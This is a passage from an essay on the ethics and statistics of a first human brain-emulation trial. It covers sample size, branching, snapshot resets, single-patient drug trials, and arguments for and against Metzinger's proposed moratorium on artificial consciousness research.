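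The bound depends only on the count. A single subject, like any sentinel, is a fairly good test for faults in the shared software, such as simulated lungs that would make everybody feel suffocated, but it shows very little about how people vary.

The TGN1412 protocol called for 32 volunteers. According to the Royal Statistical Society, the application stated that this number was not based on a formal statistical assessment but was sufficient for the trial's objectives. The society replied that investigators can justify a sample size better once they have defined "safety". Investigators planning a one-subject trial could honestly promise only a narrow finding, for instance that this donor's emulation, on this version of the software, completed a 20-minute run without any of the listed harms.

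### Continuing, branching or finding another donor

The team could keep its one subject and lengthen the runs, much as some accelerated titration trials move a patient up to a higher dose. This avoids creating another subject, but it makes the cause of any harm harder to identify. If the subject completes runs of one and ten minutes and then panics 40 minutes into a planned hour, the cause could be the 40 minutes without a break, the total of 51 minutes, a fear circuit strengthened by the earlier runs, or dread of a third waking after disliking the first two.

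Learning can also make a long run look safer than it is. By the third run the subject knows the room and the staff, but a new subject who started with an hour-long run would know neither. Repeated success with one person is also weak evidence about how the next person's emulation will respond. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of people's emulations would panic every time they woke and the rest never would. A subject who stayed calm in the first run would stay calm in all ten, but the next donor's emulation would still have a 30% chance of panicking.

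To separate the length of a run from the effects of earlier ones, the team could start a fresh branch from the original snapshot and run it for the full hour. But that adds another subject, and branches of one donor provide much less evidence than their number suggests. If *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of any two branches, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always the same, a standard formula gives the number of independent subjects they are worth:

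effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 20 branches and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of subjects is 20 / 16.2, or about 1.2. Adding branches hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 1.25 here. If all 20 came through unharmed, the upper bound on the risk to a new donor's emulation would still be roughly 90%, compared with 14% for 20 unrelated subjects. Nobody knows the real correlation, and it would presumably differ between harms. Panic at learning of the donor's death might be nearly the same in every branch, while a seizure that depended on random noise might occur in only some.

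Branches are more useful for questions about the one donor. Suppose again that the correlation is 0.8, and that the donor's first branch has a 10% risk of panic. The second branch's risk falls to 2% if the first stays calm and rises to 82% if the first panics, so one branch should always go first. Later branches can compare conditions, as researchers do with identical twins. For example, a friend could greet one branch and a stranger the other. Any difference between their reactions is unlikely to come from personality. However, each branch that reacts badly is still somebody in distress, and the result might be different for another donor.

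A second donor adds more evidence about human variation than any number of further branches at that correlation. But it also adds a new person who may suffer and will need care, and a team would need many such people for respectable statistics. Suppose the team wanted to show that the risk of harm was below 5%, and the true risk was 4%. The chance that all 59 subjects would escape harm is only 9% (0.96⁵⁹ ≈ 0.09), so the trial would probably harm someone and fail to show that the risk was below 5%. On average, 2.4 subjects would be harmed.

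For a first trial, the best compromise seems to be one donor and one continuing subject. The team should add a branch only to answer a question about that donor, and a second donor only after learning what it can from the first subject's runs.

### Trials and drugs for a single patient

Medicine already has a method for studying one person, the n-of-1 trial, in which a doctor alternates a treatment with a placebo several times, in random order, and compares how the patient does in each period. It suits stable, long-lasting conditions and drugs that wear off quickly, and it usually needs a gap between periods so that the effects of one don't carry over into the next. The result applies to that patient, and the doctor often doesn't need it to apply to anyone else.

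Restoring the emulation from a snapshot taken before the previous run removes every trace of that run, but the team would then be comparing two branches rather than two periods in one life. If the team continues the same subject instead, its memories carry over, so a gap between runs doesn't fully remove the effects of the earlier one.

Individualised genetic drugs are a closer parallel, because a doctor may have to give a new substance to the only person who will ever take it. Kim and colleagues (2019) described milasen, a drug they designed for one girl with Batten disease, a fatal disorder of the nervous system. They raised her dose from 3.5 to 42 milligrams. Her seizures became shorter and less frequent, and the team reported no serious adverse events, but the disease continued and she died in 2021.

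The researchers who treated one girl with milasen relied on more than her results. They had tested milasen in rats, and its chemistry closely resembled that of nusinersen, an approved drug. They could also compare her seizures after treatment with records from before it. In 2025, Musunuru and colleagues reported giving a baby with a rare liver disorder a gene-editing therapy made for his mutation. Since they could not undo an edit, they gave a low dose first and a higher one about a month later.

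Borrowed evidence does not always predict harm. Two children with a severe form of epilepsy received another individualised drug, valeriasen, which at first reduced their seizures. Both developed hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, and one died. After a single case, doctors might have blamed the underlying disease, but the second case made that explanation much less plausible.

In November 2025, two leaders of the US Food and Drug Administration, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, proposed approving therapies tailored to individual patients after success in several consecutive patients, even if each had received a slightly different version. This would test the method that the versions share. In emulation, the shared method is the simulator, and the donor's brain data differ between subjects. Ten laboratories that each ran one subject without harm could pool their results and get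 an upper bound of 26% on the risk of harm, instead of ten separate bounds of 95%, if they used the same simulator and definitions of harm. The Royal Statistical Society wanted regulators to give drug companies a way to share data on serious reactions in first trials, and emulation laboratories would need one even more.

The ethical justification for milasen is harder to apply to emulations. The drug's designers could accept great uncertainty because the girl they made it for was dying and had no other treatment, whereas an emulation becomes a patient only if an earlier run has left it with a fault to repair.

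### What a reset does

A team with only one snapshot will be tempted to return to it whenever a run goes badly. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company repeatedly erases Emma's memory after choices it dislikes, adjusts her and tests her again. It also rolls her back to states in which she works well, such as just after a nap, because her performance falls sharply after a hundred subjective years without a reset. One stage of her training takes about 10 million subjective years, or just under two years of real time. If she never ran for more than a century between resets, that stage included at least 100,000 runs.

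Resetting a subject does not undo harm. Derek Parfit (1984) imagined waking in hospital, unsure whether he had gone through ten hours of agonising surgery the day before and forgotten it, or was about to have one painful hour. Most people would hope for the ten hours, because they would be over. That shows how strongly we prefer our pain to be in the past, but a friend adding up the patient's total pain would still choose the single hour. A subject who has been reset is like the patient whose surgery is over, and the protocol should require investigators to include harm from before the reset in the subject's total, as the friend would.

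It is less clear whether a reset also ends a life. Bradley and Saad allow that a person might survive having their memory erased, but hold that the routine deletion of whole copies of Emma destroys people. This distinction is hard to apply to software. An engineer could undo the last hour's changes to a running emulation, or delete it and start a snapshot from an hour ago. Both procedures can leave the same program in the same state. Unless the continuity of the physical process matters, it would be strange to call the first amnesia and the second death.

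It makes more sense to judge a reset, like any abandoned branch, by how much life it removes. People who think every branch is a new person would object that even a 20-minute reset is a death, and their objection is a reason to pause and store a branch instead of deleting it. But storage only postpones the problem. Bradley and Saad point out that backups reduce wrongful destruction by increasing wrongful creation, and they ask what would keep the backups from eventually being destroyed.

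Resets can also hide failures from the subject. If someone asked the final version of Emma how the company had treated her, she would answer sincerely but leave out nearly everything. A trial that relied on its subject's own account would have the same problem, because the branch that gives the interview remembers only its own past. Someone outside the team should therefore keep a log that nobody can edit, recording each start, each reset and the total subjective time for every snapshot. Guardians should read the log before they read any interview.

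Bradley and Saad do not present Emma's treatment as typical or likely. But a team that stops after a panic attack, corrects a fault and starts again is doing some of what Emma's makers did, on a small scale. The two cases differ in how many times the team restarts, whether it keeps the branch that panicked, and whether the correction is for the subject's benefit.

### The case for not starting

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argues that such research could cause a large and irreversible increase in suffering, and that nobody can calculate the risk while there is no good theory of consciousness or of suffering. He also proposes a duty to fund research that would reduce this ignorance, and accepts that its results might end the ban early or extend it.

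Metzinger also lists four conditions he considers necessary for suffering. The system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, be able to represent states as bad, and be unable to recognize those states as representations. Blocking any one of these would prevent suffering, and Metzinger thinks engineers might manage this in some artificial systems. They could hardly do it in a faithful human emulation, because an awake human meets all four conditions. He also holds that no one should intentionally create an artificial conscious self, however simple.

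The ban would stop the human trial and also the animal work that should come before it, because under almost any reading of the ban, emulating a mouse knowingly risks artificial consciousness. Researchers could still study isolated circuits and look for better measures of suffering in people and living animals. Metzinger admits that even the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might produce the first case of it.

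Bradley and Saad reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They write mainly about attempts to give AI systems safe goals, and they find ten ways in which these could wrong a system like Emma. A short medical-style trial could avoid several of them, such as brainwashing and unpaid labour, but others are harder to avoid. The team would create somebody mainly to gain knowledge that would chiefly help others, knowing that the subject might suffer. It would also face what Bradley and Saad call the meta-challenge of showing that it has overlooked no other serious wrongs, including harms that humans cannot undergo or imagine. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have resolved these issues.

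The argument still has force if we doubt that an emulation could feel anything. Bradley and Saad think it unreasonable to put the chance that Emma has interests like a person's below 1%, and even at 1% the expected harm is enormous. Much of that harm comes from the scale of her story, since 1% of 10 million years is 100,000 years, while 1% of a 25-minute run is 15 seconds. The expected harm is therefore much smaller in a small trial, but Bradley and Saad also argue that airlines may not impose a 1% risk of grave harm on their passengers, and that point still applies. A 1% estimate is also very low. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how likely it was that some brain simulations could in principle have experiences, and the median answer was 88%.

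The Royal Statistical Society's recommendations class any drug that is the first of its kind as high-risk and rule out healthy volunteers when the risk is high. A high-risk drug can still go to patients who might benefit from it, but a first emulation has no corresponding group, so the rule, applied literally, would forbid the first run.

#### Replies

In *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, Krzanowski (2024) accuses Metzinger of a category mistake, like saying that the number two is blue. He argues that we know people suffer, but that Metzinger transfers this property to imaginary machines and then to real future ones without evidence that they are equivalent. He considers such speculation fine in philosophy but not enough to justify a ban, though he accepts the proposal as a general warning about uncontrolled AI development.

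The objection partly misreads Metzinger. Krzanowski says Metzinger claims that every conscious system will suffer, but Metzinger says we can easily conceive of self-conscious beings who don't. The objection is also weakest for emulations, because their makers deliberately copy the workings of a brain that could suffer. And safety rules often have to cover things nobody has yet observed. Bostrom imagines two pest exterminators about to gas a sealed building when one of them hears what may be knocking. It would be reckless to carry on just because the sound might be the wind.

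Others might argue that a good life afterwards would make up for a bad hour. Bradley and Saad answer with Eric Schwitzgebel's example that supporting a colleague's pay rise does not entitle you to punch her on the nose. Compensation also can't pass from one person to another, so a happy life for the continuing branch does not compensate a branch that the team deleted.

Bradley and Saad argue that a laboratory that refuses to wait because a less careful rival would go first is helping to create the race it fears, and that the leading laboratory has a special duty not to contribute to one. The laboratory's reason would deserve more weight if a rival were about to start. But a human emulation is probably decades away, so there is time to agree on rules that would bind both laboratories.

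Rothblatt doubts that such rules will come in time. She predicts that regulators will see "just code", so the first conscious copies will have little formal protection, and by the time people accept them as conscious the question will be moot. She also expects that some tortured minds will be created by accident, but she does not think this is a reason to abandon the project, just as unexpected side effects are not a reason to abandon drugs. If she is right about the regulators, that is a reason to settle the rules before anyone has a product to defend.

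The strongest objection to delaying the first run is probably that, if emulation is a way for dying people to survive, some will die who could have been saved. But the donor's scan or a well-preserved brain can be stored, at some risk of loss, so the run can still happen later. Delay also does not harm anyone who does not yet exist.

On balance, the case for delay is convincing now, but the delay shouldn't end on a fixed date. If the estimates are right, Metzinger's moratorium could expire before anyone can emulate a human brain. It would be better to make the first run depend on long, uneventful runs in animal emulations, a measure of distress that works in subjects who can't report it, and an independent guardian with the money to care for whoever wakes up. Meeting these conditions would still leave some uncertainty that only a human run could reduce. Requiring certainty about the first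 subject would therefore in effect ban human runs permanently, and anyone who required it would have to justify a permanent ban.
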